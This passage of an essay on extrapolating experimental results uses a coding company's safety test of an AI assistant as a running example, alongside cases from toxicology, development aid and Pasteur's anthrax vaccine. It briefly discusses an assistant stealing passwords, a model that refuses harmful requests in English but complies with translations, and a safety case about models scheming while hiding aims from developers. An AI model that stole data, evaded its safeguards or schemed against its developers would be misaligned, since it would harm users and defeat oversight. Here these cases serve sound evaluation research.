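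The adducts show how Steel hopes to break the extrapolator's circle, in which nobody can justify an extrapolation without already knowing the answer. Adducts form after both phases of metabolism, so comparing them should reveal an important difference in either phase. A toxicologist can make this comparison without measuring every enzyme in people or giving anyone cancer. Human cells formed more adducts than rats did, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a minimum for people. Trott also notes, as a weakness of the comparison, that the rat figures came from live animals and the human figures from cells in a dish.

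Steel seems to escape the circle in the case of aflatoxin. The evidence about human cells was partial, and without the rat studies it would not have shown that adducts lead to cancer in a living body. But few cases are likely to be so favourable. Reiss objects that mechanisms are often hard to learn even in the animal, and that biologists may accept that a cause has its effect long before they work out the mechanism. Steel concedes that the problem is worse in social science. The comparison also fails if the cause can produce the effect by a route that bypasses the stage compared. Khosrowi adds that the method aims at qualitative conclusions. It can support the claim that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but the coding company needs to know how often its assistant will do harm.

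Introducing something new can also change the mechanism. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's example of a government irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Rich and poor villagers both gained at first. But two crops required quick harvests, and landowners came to prefer renting combine harvesters to hiring labourers. Poor villagers earned less in wages, and landowners cut back the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure labour. An economist could have understood the village perfectly before the project and still predicted the outcome wrongly. Similarly, programmers who find a coding assistant reliable may stop reading the code it writes and so no longer catch its mistakes.

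### Valid arguments and doubtful premises

Philosophers commonly assume that extrapolation is inductive, meaning that the conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, argues that some of these inferences are deductive. The company's calculation can take that form:

1. In the test, the assistant misbehaved in 0.1 percent of short questions and 2 percent of long tasks.
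2. Its rate for each type of task is the same in use as in the test.
3. In use, 40 percent of tasks are short questions and 60 percent are long tasks.
4. So the assistant misbehaves in 1.24 percent of tasks in use.

The conclusion follows necessarily from the premises. Marcellesi distinguishes predictive inferences from explanatory ones and holds that we already have a satisfactory account of when predictive inferences are good. Marcellesi therefore thinks Steel is wrong to require such an account to break the extrapolator's circle. One possible defence of this position is that a theory of extrapolation only needs to state the conditions for a good inference, and others can find out whether those conditions hold in a given case.

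The argument is right about validity, but it moves the company's uncertainty into the premises without reducing it. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue that deducing causal conclusions requires assumptions about external validity. In an earlier version, they add that these assumptions ultimately rest on qualitative and theoretical understanding.

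Khosrowi asks for more than validity. An extrapolation succeeds, on this account, only if it meets four conditions:

- It reaches a conclusion of the kind that the investigator wanted.
- The evidence and assumptions justify enough confidence in that conclusion.
- The conclusion turns out to be accurate enough, which nobody can check until afterwards.
- The original study remains relevant to the conclusion.

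How much is enough depends on the stakes. The condition of relevance is Khosrowi's version of the extrapolator's circle, and one way to judge whether a calculation meets it is to ask how much the conclusion would change if the study had produced a different result. The company's calculation does well by that standard, because if the assistant had failed 4 percent of long tasks in the test, the estimate for use would have been 2.44 percent instead of 1.24 percent. The third premise doesn't make the test redundant, since a company can learn what its customers ask for without learning anything about misbehaviour.

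The second premise is the problem, because checking it directly means measuring misbehaviour among users, which would make the test unnecessary. Khosrowi expects this problem to be common. Khosrowi considers Bareinboim and Pearl's strategy the most ambitious and most demanding of the existing ones, and doubts that analysts will routinely have the causal knowledge it requires. When they do, they may often be able to work out the effect without the experiment.

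Pearl and Bareinboim had already answered this criticism. They say that their method needs knowledge not vastly different from what any principled causal study without an experiment needs, and that their analysis at least shows what one would need to know. That seems a reasonable defence of writing the assumptions down. The company may also be able to check its second premise without measuring everything. It could compare the rates in testing and in use at one customer and, if they match, apply the calculation to a thousand others. It would still be assuming that those customers resemble the first, but this is a smaller assumption than the one it started with.

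### The record in health research

Health researchers have used these methods on real trials, so there is some record of how they perform. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that transported a numerical estimate to a different population. Forty-four of them mainly developed new methods, and 20 applied existing methods to a practical question.

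The obvious check is to compare the transported estimate with the effect that researchers found in the target. Of the 20 applied studies, 11 had full or partial data on treatment and outcomes there, and 6 of those made the comparison. The other 9 had no such data and could not. (The count of 6 may be slightly low. Another study, of lung cancer patients, set out to see how well survival estimates from the United States would match those in Canada.)

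The review gives no overall figure for the accuracy of transported estimates, whereas Mitchell reported how often laboratory effects in psychology changed sign in the field. The six studies also measured accuracy in different ways. Three of them, two on housing vouchers and one on secondhand smoke in pregnancy, calculated how much of the gap between the effects in two places the adjustment had closed. If an effect is 10 in the first place and 4 in the second, and the transported estimate is 7, the adjustment accounts for half of the gap. Others looked at prediction errors or at whether confidence intervals overlapped.

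Twelve of the 20 applied studies in the review reported no specific method for choosing which variables to adjust for. Only three tested the central assumption, that the relation between treatment, personal characteristics and outcome was the same in both populations. Manke-Reimers and colleagues note that this test requires full data from the target, so researchers who could run it could already estimate the effect there directly.

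*Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements besides a sound original study. First, the treatment must be the same in the study and the target population, and taking part in the study must not itself change the outcome. Second, researchers must have measured the variables that matter. Third, every relevant kind of person in the target population must also appear in the study, which may not be the case even when the data are good.

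The researchers illustrate the method with a trial of two chemotherapy regimens in 3,871 women with breast cancer, who enrolled between 2002 and 2010. The target population was 46,739 women diagnosed from 2018 to 2022. By then, doctors tested much more often for HER2, a protein that affects how the cancer behaves, so HER2 status was unknown for 53 percent of the trial patients but only 10 percent of the target. The researchers had to combine "negative" and "unknown" into one category. Because the two groups differed so much in HER2 status and age, weighting could not make them match on all their other characteristics. For some characteristics, the weighted trial group did not fall between the original trial group and the target, so the adjustment had either overshot or moved the wrong way.

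The coding company would have a similar problem with any kind of task its test left out. If such tasks make up 5 percent of use, and the assistant misbehaves in 1.24 percent of the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.2 percent, and reweighting the test results cannot narrow that range.

### What a language model has in place of age and metabolism

The coding company can most easily use variables it can record, such as the language of a request, its length, and the assistant's tools and permissions. It can estimate the mix from an earlier model's use, for instance by sampling and replaying real conversations. It has much less reason to think that its list of variables is complete. Doctors know from long experience that age and other illnesses often change how patients respond to a drug. Testers of language models have less experience, and may have to test a variable to discover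 that it matters, as Gaikwad did with translation.

A longer list also requires a larger test. Reiss points out that each additional factor requires more experiments, and that the effect of one factor may depend on which others are present. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of task. A test of 10,000 tasks spread evenly across them would contain about ten of each kind, far too few to distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 0.1 percent from one of 2 percent.

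Mechanisms are even harder to compare. Unless the company has updated the model, the same program runs in the test and in use, so in one sense the mechanism is identical. Yet that program may refuse a request in English and comply with its translation. To predict which differences in input matter, the company would need to know how the model gets from a request to a refusal, much as toxicologists know how aflatoxin leads to cancer.

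Steel's idea may work better when applied to an agent's actions. An assistant that steals passwords from a file has to open that file first, and it may open such files far more often than it steals anything. The company could count how often the assistant opens them in the test and among a few customers. A much higher count among customers would be a reason to distrust the test result, even before anyone had seen a theft. Similar counts would be weaker evidence of safety, because the assistant could still do harm without opening such a file.

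## The view that usefulness is settled by studying the context of use

To calculate a harm rate for its customers, the coding company had to assume that long tasks go wrong as often in use as in the test. People who hold the third view would start by studying the customers. They think that whether a theory or experimental result is useful in a particular setting is an empirical question about that setting. Nobody can deduce the answer from the theory, however well confirmed, or from the result's success elsewhere. If a hospital wants to use the assistant, somebody has to find out what its programmers would do with it before anyone can say how much the 520 clean answers matter there.

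Test results can count as evidence only after someone has used facts about the setting to show why they are relevant. Philosophers of science have developed this view mostly from cases in development aid, cancer research and history.

### What a successful trial establishes

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) separates three claims that researchers often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good randomised trial can establish the first, but policymakers need the third, and official advice on how to establish it is limited. The US Department of Education told schools to look for successful trials in two or more typical settings, including schools like their own. Cartwright calls advice of this kind vague, hard to follow and generally bad.

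The trouble is that most policies are only partial causes. They need support factors, which are conditions that must be present for the policy to have its effect, as a match needs oxygen to light. Cartwright writes the outcome for each person as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

- u is the person and Y(u) is the outcome, such as a reading score.
- X(u) is the policy, such as a smaller class.
- a(u) is a baseline, and W(u) is the contribution of other causes that act separately from the policy.
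- b(u) is how much the policy contributes for that person, which depends on the person's support factors.

In an ideal trial, the difference between the treated and untreated groups equals the average of b(u) times the difference in X between the groups. Suppose smaller classes add 10 points for pupils with a good teacher and nothing for the rest. If 80 percent of the pupils in the trial have good teachers, the average gain will be 8 points. In a state where only 30 percent do, it will be 3 points. Permission to run code had the same role in the company's calculation for long tasks as a good teacher has here. The averages in the two places are certain to match only if every combination of support factors is equally common in both, though they can also match by chance.

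An analyst who knew the support factors could reweight for them, as Pearl and Bareinboim recommend. But reweighting assumes that the same equation holds in the new place, and Cartwright doubts that we can take this for granted. Her example is three toasters on sale in Oxford, priced from £41.46 to £158.03, which did the same job but presumably had different insides. If products engineered for the same task differ so much, anyone who thinks two societies share a causal structure should produce evidence for it.

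With Jeremy Hardie, Cartwright set out what a policymaker has to establish in what they call the effectiveness argument. Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of their book, gives its steps:

1. The policy had a positive effect in the study population.
2. It can play a similar causal role in the target population, meaning that it is among the causes of the outcome there.
3. The support factors it needs are present in the target population.
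4. So it will have a positive effect on at least some people in the target population.

The conclusion is weak, since a policy that helps some people may harm a larger number. Weinberger describes this conclusion as the minimum policymakers must establish before going ahead. A trial supplies only the first premise, and the other two are about the target.

### A nutrition programme in two countries

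In 1980 a programme to reduce child malnutrition began in Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India. Health workers weighed children, taught mothers to feed them better on small budgets, and gave extra food to the malnourished. The programme covered the rural parts of the worst-affected districts, home to about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell quickly, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes there with half to three quarters of the fall.

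The Bank then helped to fund a US$67.4 million project in Bangladesh on the same model. Save the Children UK concluded that after six years malnutrition was as common in project areas as elsewhere, although carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

Cartwright attributes the failure to differences in how families worked. Many families gave the child the project's food in place of the child's usual share, which went to somebody else. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping. In households where a wife lived with her husband's mother, a sizeable minority, the mother-in-law was in charge of the women's work. The programme had taught mothers, who often did not decide what the child ate. The Bank's appraisal document had mentioned mothers 35 times, mothers-in-law once and husbands once.

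On this account, the second premise failed. Educating mothers helped improve nutrition in Tamil Nadu because mothers there controlled the food. The two places probably shared a more abstract principle, that children eat better if somebody teaches the person who controls their food, provided there is enough food. Cartwright and Hardie recommend looking for such principles, which they call a vertical search, as well as checking for support factors, which they call a horizontal search.

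Weinberger objects that the premise that failed depends on how the equation is written. An analyst could use a single equation for both countries that includes the mother's education and the mother-in-law's education, each with its own support factors. The second premise would then be true in Bangladesh, and the third would be false because the mother lacked authority over food. Weinberger suggests that the useful advice in the second premise is to describe the cause in the way that best carries over to other settings. But the evidence from Tamil Nadu could not show which description that was. "Educate the person who supervises the child" is just as abstract as "educate the person who controls the food", but it would have led to teaching different lessons to different people.

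The Bangladesh result is also less clear than philosophers' accounts of it suggest. The World Bank staff responsible for the project rated its outcome satisfactory, but the Bank's separate evaluation department rated it moderately unsatisfactory in *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), which Howard White wrote. White found a limited effect, whereas Save the Children had found none. Extra food improved children's nutrition, especially among the most malnourished, and more women in project areas adopted better practices.

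White also found failures that had little to do with who ran the household:

- Almost 70 percent of the children who qualified for extra food were not getting it. One reason was that the local workers had trouble reading growth charts. When White's team showed ten of them a chart of a child growing adequately, none recognised it as such.
- Over a third of the women whose children did get the food had never discussed nutrition with the worker or attended a session about it.
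- In project areas, 94 percent of women said that they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 percent did so.

Teaching every mother-in-law in Bangladesh would not have solved these problems. The family structure that philosophers emphasise probably explains only part of the shortfall, and the evidence does not show how much. The case still supports the general thesis, because all of these explanations came from studying Bangladesh, and more evidence from Tamil Nadu would not have revealed them.

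### Results that do travel

Some results hold in many different settings, and defenders of this view have to explain why. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, gives the example of the Heimlich manoeuvre, the abdominal thrusts that clear a blocked airway. It works on almost anybody because it depends on structures that nearly all human bodies share. Such a cause has a stable tendency. It makes the same contribution wherever it is present, even when something else outweighs it, just as the earth still pulls on a pin that a magnet is lifting.

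School class sizes show how hard it can be to tell whether a tendency is operating. Trials in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved reading. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores hardly improved. The state made the change within about a year, which doubled its need for teachers and classrooms, and quality fell. Cartwright, in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, reports the usual explanation, that smaller classes helped as much as ever but worse teaching cancelled the gain. Weinberger describes the same events as a case of missing support factors. Which explanation is right matters to a school that can't hire better teachers. If the effects of class size and teaching add together, smaller classes will still help its pupils, but if small classes work only with good teachers, they may do nothing. Somebody would have to compare large and small classes with equally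 weak teachers to decide between the explanations.

An intervention can also have an effect in a new setting that it didn't have in the old one. British social workers have worried about pressing parents to attend parenting classes. The classes may teach a father to care for his child better, but in a community where compulsory attendance is a public humiliation, he may become violent, possibly towards the child. Someone who checked only whether the support factors for learning were present would miss this risk. Cartwright offers it as a possibility and gives no data on how often it happens.

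Cartwright admits that nobody has a systematic account of the evidence needed to show that a cause has a stable tendency, and concludes that there is "no substitute for knowing a lot".

### Starting with a claim about the target

Reiss thinks researchers should begin with a hypothesis about the target, such as that vinyl chloride causes liver cancer in people, and ask what evidence that hypothesis needs. Reiss objects to beginning with whether a result transfers, because that encourages researchers to establish something about a model system first and then look for a way to apply it.

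Direct support for a hypothesis is evidence that researchers should expect to see if it is true, such as more liver cancer among workers exposed to vinyl chloride. Indirect support is evidence against other explanations of the direct support. For example, one possible explanation for the rise in recorded lung cancer deaths in the first half of the twentieth century was misdiagnosis. A 1955 study found that this could be correct only if diagnostic error were about ten times as great among men as among women, and ten times as great among older people as among younger people, which was very unlikely. Reiss grades a hypothesis as having weak, moderate or strong warrant, or as proved, according to how many of the important alternatives researchers have ruled out.

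The coding company could start with the hypothesis that its assistant will rarely produce harmful code for one bank. If reviewers read a sample of the bank's sessions and found almost no harmful code, that would directly support the hypothesis. The company would then have to make sure that the reviewers hadn't missed subtle cases and that the bank's programmers hadn't given the assistant only trivial work that month. The test on 520 prompts would be further evidence, with no special status.

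Reiss uses a calculation to show when studying a model system is better than studying the target directly. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis about the target is true after the best available direct study. Let q be the probability that the corresponding hypothesis about the model system is true after the best study of that system, and r the probability that what holds in the model system also holds in the target. Studying the model system is better only if r × q is greater than p. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, then q must be greater than 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82.

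The calculation also implies that if r is only 0.6, the detour cannot raise the probability above 0.6 even when the test is perfect, so the company would do better with a direct study that gives 0.7. Adding prompts to the test increases q but leaves r unchanged. The calculation understates the probability that the detour gives, because the claim about the target could be true even if the claim about the model system is false, and r × q leaves that chance out. It also treats the two studies as alternatives, although a company can do both, and it gives each method a fixed reliability, an assumption that Reiss attributes to opponents and rejects.

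Animal studies can still bear on human cancer without a judgement about whether the animal resembles people, through a bridge principle, which is a general statement connecting animal results to human cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) provides one: every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a new substance causes cancer in people, researchers should expect a positive result in some animal, and a positive result directly supports the hypothesis that the substance causes cancer in people. Reiss argues that with this principle it doesn't matter whether the animal is a good model, whereas Steel had to decide which animal was the better model for aflatoxin.

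The principle supports less than it may seem to. In Reiss's scheme, direct support alone gives a hypothesis no warrant, because substances that are harmless to people might also cause cancer in some animal. IARC allows strong animal evidence to move a substance from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic, but Reiss looked through many of its reports and found that this very rarely happens. He suggests that the move would require a stronger principle, one that allows an inference from cancer in animals to cancer in people.

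If the principle holds for substances nobody has studied yet, a substance that causes no cancer in any species is not a human carcinogen. But a clean result in rats alone does not rule out cancer in other species. For the coding company, the equivalent principle would be that every assistant that did serious harm in use had first failed a test like this one. If that were true, a clean result would be reassuring even if the prompts looked nothing like users' requests. To support the principle, the company would need a record of harmful assistants and their earlier test results.

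Laboratory results can also show investigators what to look for. Vinyl chloride caused angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer, in mice and rats, and doctors later found the same cancer in people who had been exposed to the chemical. A modest excess of liver cancer in general would have been hard to interpret, because it has many causes, such as alcohol and hepatitis. An excess of angiosarcoma had few other possible explanations. The human data justified the conclusion that vinyl chloride causes this cancer in people, but the animal studies had given investigators a hypothesis specific enough to check.

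### Fragile relations and the case worker

Northcott gives an account of when this kind of local work is necessary. A car radiator might crack because the water in it froze overnight. If water always freezes on cold nights and radiators are always rigid, a mechanic only has to confirm that the night was cold, that the radiator had water in it, and that it is cracked.

In a second case, some drivers use antifreeze and some radiators are made of a material that stretches, and it takes a long investigation to find out which cars these are. The physics is the same, since water still expands when it freezes. But a cold night now cracks only some radiators, and the mechanic can't easily predict which. The relation between cold nights and cracked radiators, which was stable in the first case, is now fragile.

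According to Wang's (2025) review of Northcott's book *Science for a Fragile World*, a relation is fragile if, in the relevant range of circumstances, it does not hold predictably enough to favour one research strategy, which Northcott calls Stability-Theorist, over another, called Case-Worker. A Stability-Theorist confidently applies a general theory and fills in the local details, while a Case-Worker has to find out each time which theory, if any, applies.

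Clarke (2026), in *Robert Northcott's Science for a Fragile World*, uses Coulomb's law to distinguish fragility from noise. A charged particle's motion may be hard to predict because many forces act on it, but physicists can still say how much difference its charge makes. The difference a national lockdown makes to the spread of an infectious disease is itself hard to predict. It probably depends on household size, trust in government, whether people can work from home and much else, and nobody has a well-supported theory of how these factors combine.

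Northcott's main historical example is the unofficial truces between enemy soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War. Some theorists explain them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish a betrayal, so cooperation may become the better choice. As Wang recounts, the repeated game does not explain why truces arose in some places and not in others, or why they ended when they did. Historians who used regimental archives, soldiers' letters and interviews with veterans found that truces tended to arise between non-elite units. Soldiers came to feel morally bound by the truces, and sometimes a single hothead ended one.

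General theories can still suggest what to look for. But evidence that a theory was true elsewhere does not show that it applies in the present case, so an investigator has to show that separately. For example, Gaikwad's finding that a small model gave unsafe answers in translation gives the coding company a good reason to check what the assistant does for customers who write in Swahili, but it does not establish that this assistant will fail for them.

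### Safety as a property of a model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by examining a model alone, because safety depends largely on the context in which people use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. The model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would also stop legitimate marketing. Similarly, a request for a program that records every keystroke could come from a thief or from a company testing its own security. The 520 test prompts are openly harmful requests,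 so they are a poor guide to what the assistant will do for a thief who doesn't mention the theft.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They note that a developer may still choose to block all nude images, because users would lose much less than if all emails were blocked.

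They draw four practical conclusions:

- Most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.
- Assessors should ask how much risk a new model adds to what people can already do with existing technology.
- Red-teaming should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, because the answer to whether somebody can misuse a model is always yes.
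- Outsiders should lead that work, since a developer has little reason to look for misuse that it has no way to prevent.

The claim that a model lacks the context it needs is weaker for some systems than for others. An agent that writes the email and builds the fake login page has access to the harmful part. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that an analyst who reviews an account's hundreds of requests can judge the account much better than a model that receives only one request. A developer could give some of that history to the model or to a program that monitors it. A careful criminal could split the work between several accounts, so missing context would remain a problem, but the size of the problem depends on how people build and use the system.

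*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models is not useless. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment, which often depends on context and users' preferences, from hard limits on what a model may do, which are meant to hold even when someone is trying to break them. Testers can check such a limit without knowing much about ordinary users, because they are looking for any input that breaks it. The proposal in *Position* still extends beyond the model, since one of its three layers consists of safeguards that operate after release.

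Other researchers have since asked for evaluation in context. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses, although safety depends on who is using the system and for what purpose. Weidinger and colleagues proposed an alternative framework in 2023, summarised in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), in which testers examine first the model, then what happens when people use it, and then its effects on institutions and society, some of which appear only at large scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a deployed system is safe, and recommends calibrating them with data from deployment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes furthest, calling claims about a component's safety without a context of use "technical artifice".

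A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case also lacked full details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. The reviewers recommended that future reviewers get a description of both the system and its surroundings. Without one, they could not compare the tests with the use that the tests were supposed to justify.

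### Ignorance and the hope for better theory

One objection to this view is that a relation may seem fragile only because people do not yet understand it. Nobody had an equation for the motion of a pendulum until the seventeenth century, and the same equation now describes swaying footbridges, car suspensions and washing machines. If so, scientists who face an unpredictable relation should try harder to find the theory behind it, a hope Northcott calls "one more heave".

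Cancer treatment provides some support for this view. In the 1960s, as Wang recounts from Northcott's book, researchers could not have predicted that certain combinations of drugs would work better than the drug cisplatin alone. Once they understood that the drugs in a combination act in complementary ways, they could predict this reliably and use it to develop new treatments. But a detailed study of violent political groups in Germany and Italy in the 1960s and 1970s gave insights that did not extend to the American civil rights movement. Wang complains that Northcott sometimes equivocates between fragility due to ignorance, as in the cancer case, and fragility due to the world, as in the case of political violence.

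Northcott replies that the definition is meant to depend on investigators' knowledge, because scientists have to choose methods that suit what they know. This is a good answer for somebody deciding what to do today. The mechanic who can't tell which cars have antifreeze has to inspect each radiator, whether or not somebody later invents a quick test. The answer is weaker for somebody deciding what research to fund, who needs to know whether a better theory is likely to exist. Northcott argues that the record on questions such as elections is discouraging, and that close study of cases is the best way to find any stable relations there are. But that record tells us little about language models, which people have studied for a far shorter time.

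In a review of *Science for a Fragile World*, Currie (2026) objects that Northcott concentrates on single episodes and gives too little weight to general trends. Nobody can predict exactly which animals will be in a particular tidepool, for example, yet larger pools may contain more species on average, and a general theory could explain why. Similarly, the coding company needs to know the rate of harm across a million users, without having to predict which of them will be harmed. An insurer can set sensible premiums without knowing whose house will burn down, but it bases them on records of similar houses. The company would still have to show that its test prompts are as good a guide to its users.

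### General knowledge inside local inquiry

Local investigators routinely rely on general knowledge. White's team in Bangladesh assumed, without being asked to prove it, that food affects children's growth there as it does elsewhere. Reiss's bridge principle is also a generalisation, from carcinogens that researchers have studied to those they have not. Investigators who apply it to a new substance presume that it transfers, although that presumption has a good record.

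Northcott accepts that local work needs general theories, but says the evidence for using one in a particular case must come from that case. This requirement works for the truces, where historians could check the theory of repeated games against soldiers' letters, but it seems too strict for the claim that children need food. A better position is that general knowledge needs local checking in proportion to how often it has failed in similar places. That brings this view closer to the first one, whose defenders can also let the strength of the presumption depend on its past record. Reiss claims only to make do with a minimum of extrapolation, which is consistent with the bridge principle.

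Defenders also disagree about how much general knowledge to expect. Clarke finds it unclear whether Cartwright now thinks that social scientists can, with enough effort, identify most of the support factors an effect depends on. Northcott thinks that in most social science they cannot. If they can, local inquiry could eventually supply the variables that Pearl and Bareinboim's formula needs, and the second and third views would become two stages of one method.

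### The cost of looking case by case

The most practical complaint about local inquiry is that it is slow and lacks rules. Cartwright concedes that there are no set procedures for building a causal model of a particular case, and that investigators are often "at sea". Clarke similarly criticizes Northcott's book for describing what case workers have concluded without explaining how their evidence supports those conclusions.

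Local knowledge may also be wrong. Cartwright and Hardie describe a nurse who could tell early that a baby had a certain disease. After careful thought, the nurse identified the signs as changes in colour, activity and appetite, and the hospital successfully taught other nurses to look for them. Weinberger points out that this nurse happened to be right, but people's judgements about causes are not generally reliable, which is why we need trials. He suggests testing the explanation with statistical methods known as causal mediation, which can estimate how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step, such as noticing a baby's colour. If most of it passes through colour, anybody who can see the change should be able to learn the skill.

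Even so, local inquiry can be quick when it reveals an obstacle. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers on condition that they used health services and sent their children to school, and by 2010 some thirty countries had programmes of this type. Santiago Levy, who founded Progresa, has said that such a programme would obviously fail in many places that want one, in some cases because the clinics that families would have to attend do not exist. Weinberger concludes that a search for support factors is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. A bank could similarly reject the coding assistant in an afternoon if it learned that the assistant would run code on live accounts with nobody checking, but approving it would take much longer.

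In the Bangladesh project, the World Bank made decisions about expansion before the evaluation could inform them. It had planned to expand in phases and learn from each, but the project started late, so the second phase began one year after the first instead of two. The third began in March 1999, the same month the final draft of the midterm evaluation appeared. Preparation of a national programme had started before that evaluation produced results. Officials were relying on the project's own monitoring, which exaggerated its benefits. For example, pregnant women in project areas had reached the target for weight gain, but so had women in the comparison areas. Data collected where the project was running misled the Bank until somebody compared them with data from places without it.

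A company with thousands of customers has this problem with each of them, and it may replace the model before it has finished studying the first bank. Northcott answers that case studies can reveal diagnostic indicators, signs that a theory is likely to apply in a new case. For a coding assistant, one indicator might be whether programmers read the code before they run it. If the company found that harm was rare wherever they did, it could check for that habit at the next customer instead of starting again. Wang asks exactly how case studies are supposed to produce such indicators. The company would also have to presume that an indicator it found at ten banks works at a hospital.

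## The view that deployment should be made to match the test

People who hold the fourth view think a test result applies in deployment when somebody makes the deployment resemble the test. The closer the resemblance, the less anyone has to extrapolate. The coding company, for example, could control what customers do with its assistant instead of studying every customer. If it tested the assistant on short questions in English, without permission to run code, it could sell the assistant for that use alone.

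### Pasteur's farm

By 1881 Louis Pasteur had a vaccine that protected animals in his Paris laboratory against anthrax, a disease that killed French sheep and cattle. That May he tried it in public on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort. Gavi's *Scrutiny or public spectacle?* reports that after exposure to anthrax, all the vaccinated animals stayed healthy. The unvaccinated sheep and goats died, and the unvaccinated cattle survived with large swellings.

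The sociologist Latour (1999), in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, attributes the success of Pasteur's vaccine trial to careful preparation, though newspapers treated it as a prophecy come true. Pasteur's team and the agricultural societies had negotiated the conditions beforehand, and the farm had adopted the laboratory's practices where they mattered. Other farms could then use the vaccine if they followed a short list of those practices, such as disinfection, proper storage and correct timing. Latour compares scientific facts to trains, which cannot leave their rails. By his account, the vaccine failed whenever people changed the method, as in a bitter dispute with the Italians, and Pasteur always responded by checking whether they had followed his laboratory's prescriptions.

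Guala (2003), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, uses the term "radical localism" for the general thesis that experimental results never apply outside laboratory conditions. On this view, results from one laboratory apply only in other laboratories, and a farm that vaccinates successfully has become a kind of laboratory. If this is right, the coding company's 520 clean answers are no evidence about a customer who does not reproduce the test conditions.

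Latour's own account supports a weaker version of this view. Pouilly-le-Fort remained a farm, and Latour says only that Pasteur's team transformed it "in some crucial respects". Somebody still has to know which respects are crucial, which is the original problem of whether results transfer.

The history is also less simple than Latour suggests. After the trial, Pasteur announced that his vaccines were stable and could be shipped any distance. But Cassier (2008), in *Producing, Controlling and Stabilizing Pasteur's Anthrax Vaccine*, recounts that vaccinated animals began dying that same year, and in 1882 Pasteur admitted that the vaccines had weakened. They lost strength when the laboratory cultured them repeatedly and as they aged in their vials, so a farmer who followed every instruction could still have injected a weakened vaccine.

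Pasteur's laboratory had kept no stock of the vaccine from the summer of 1881 and had to recreate it from records. The laboratory then tested its vaccines continually, renewed the strains and told users to inject each delivery immediately. Pasteur's colleague Charles Chamberland recommended local laboratories for countries more than 15 or 20 days away. Despite the failures, use grew from 164,000 inoculations in 1881 to more than 900,000 in 1885.

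*Veterinarians and Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine* (Cassier, 2008) describes how vets' reports from farms helped to correct the vaccine by showing that one version of the first dose was slightly too strong. Vets also wanted trials closer to farm conditions. An agricultural society in Chartres asked to expose the animals to blood from a sheep that had just died of anthrax, instead of a laboratory culture. In the Nièvre, a vet wanted to graze vaccinated animals in "cursed meadows" known for outbreaks, but there was no outbreak that year, so the trial showed nothing. Another vet, Cagny, complained that practitioners, unlike laboratory workers, could not control the conditions they worked in.

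### Testing one difference at a time

Guala thinks exporting the laboratory is perhaps the safest way to make a result hold elsewhere, but not the only one. Investigators can also name a particular target, list how it differs from the experiment, and ask whether each difference would make the conclusion wrong. They should then test each difference severely. Guala takes the idea of severe testing from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result it predicts appears and would have been very unlikely if the hypothesis were false.

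Suppose the company repeats its 520 prompts in Swahili and again gets no harmful output. This is a severe test of the hypothesis that the rate of harm in Swahili is below one in a hundred, because a clean result would have only about a half-percent chance if the rate were that high. Like the English test, it is not a severe test for much rarer harms.

Guala's main example is preference reversal, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Someone might prefer lottery A to lottery B, yet value A at $6 and B at $8. A trader could sell this person B for $8, swap it for A, and buy A back for $6, leaving the person $2 poorer and with no lottery ticket.

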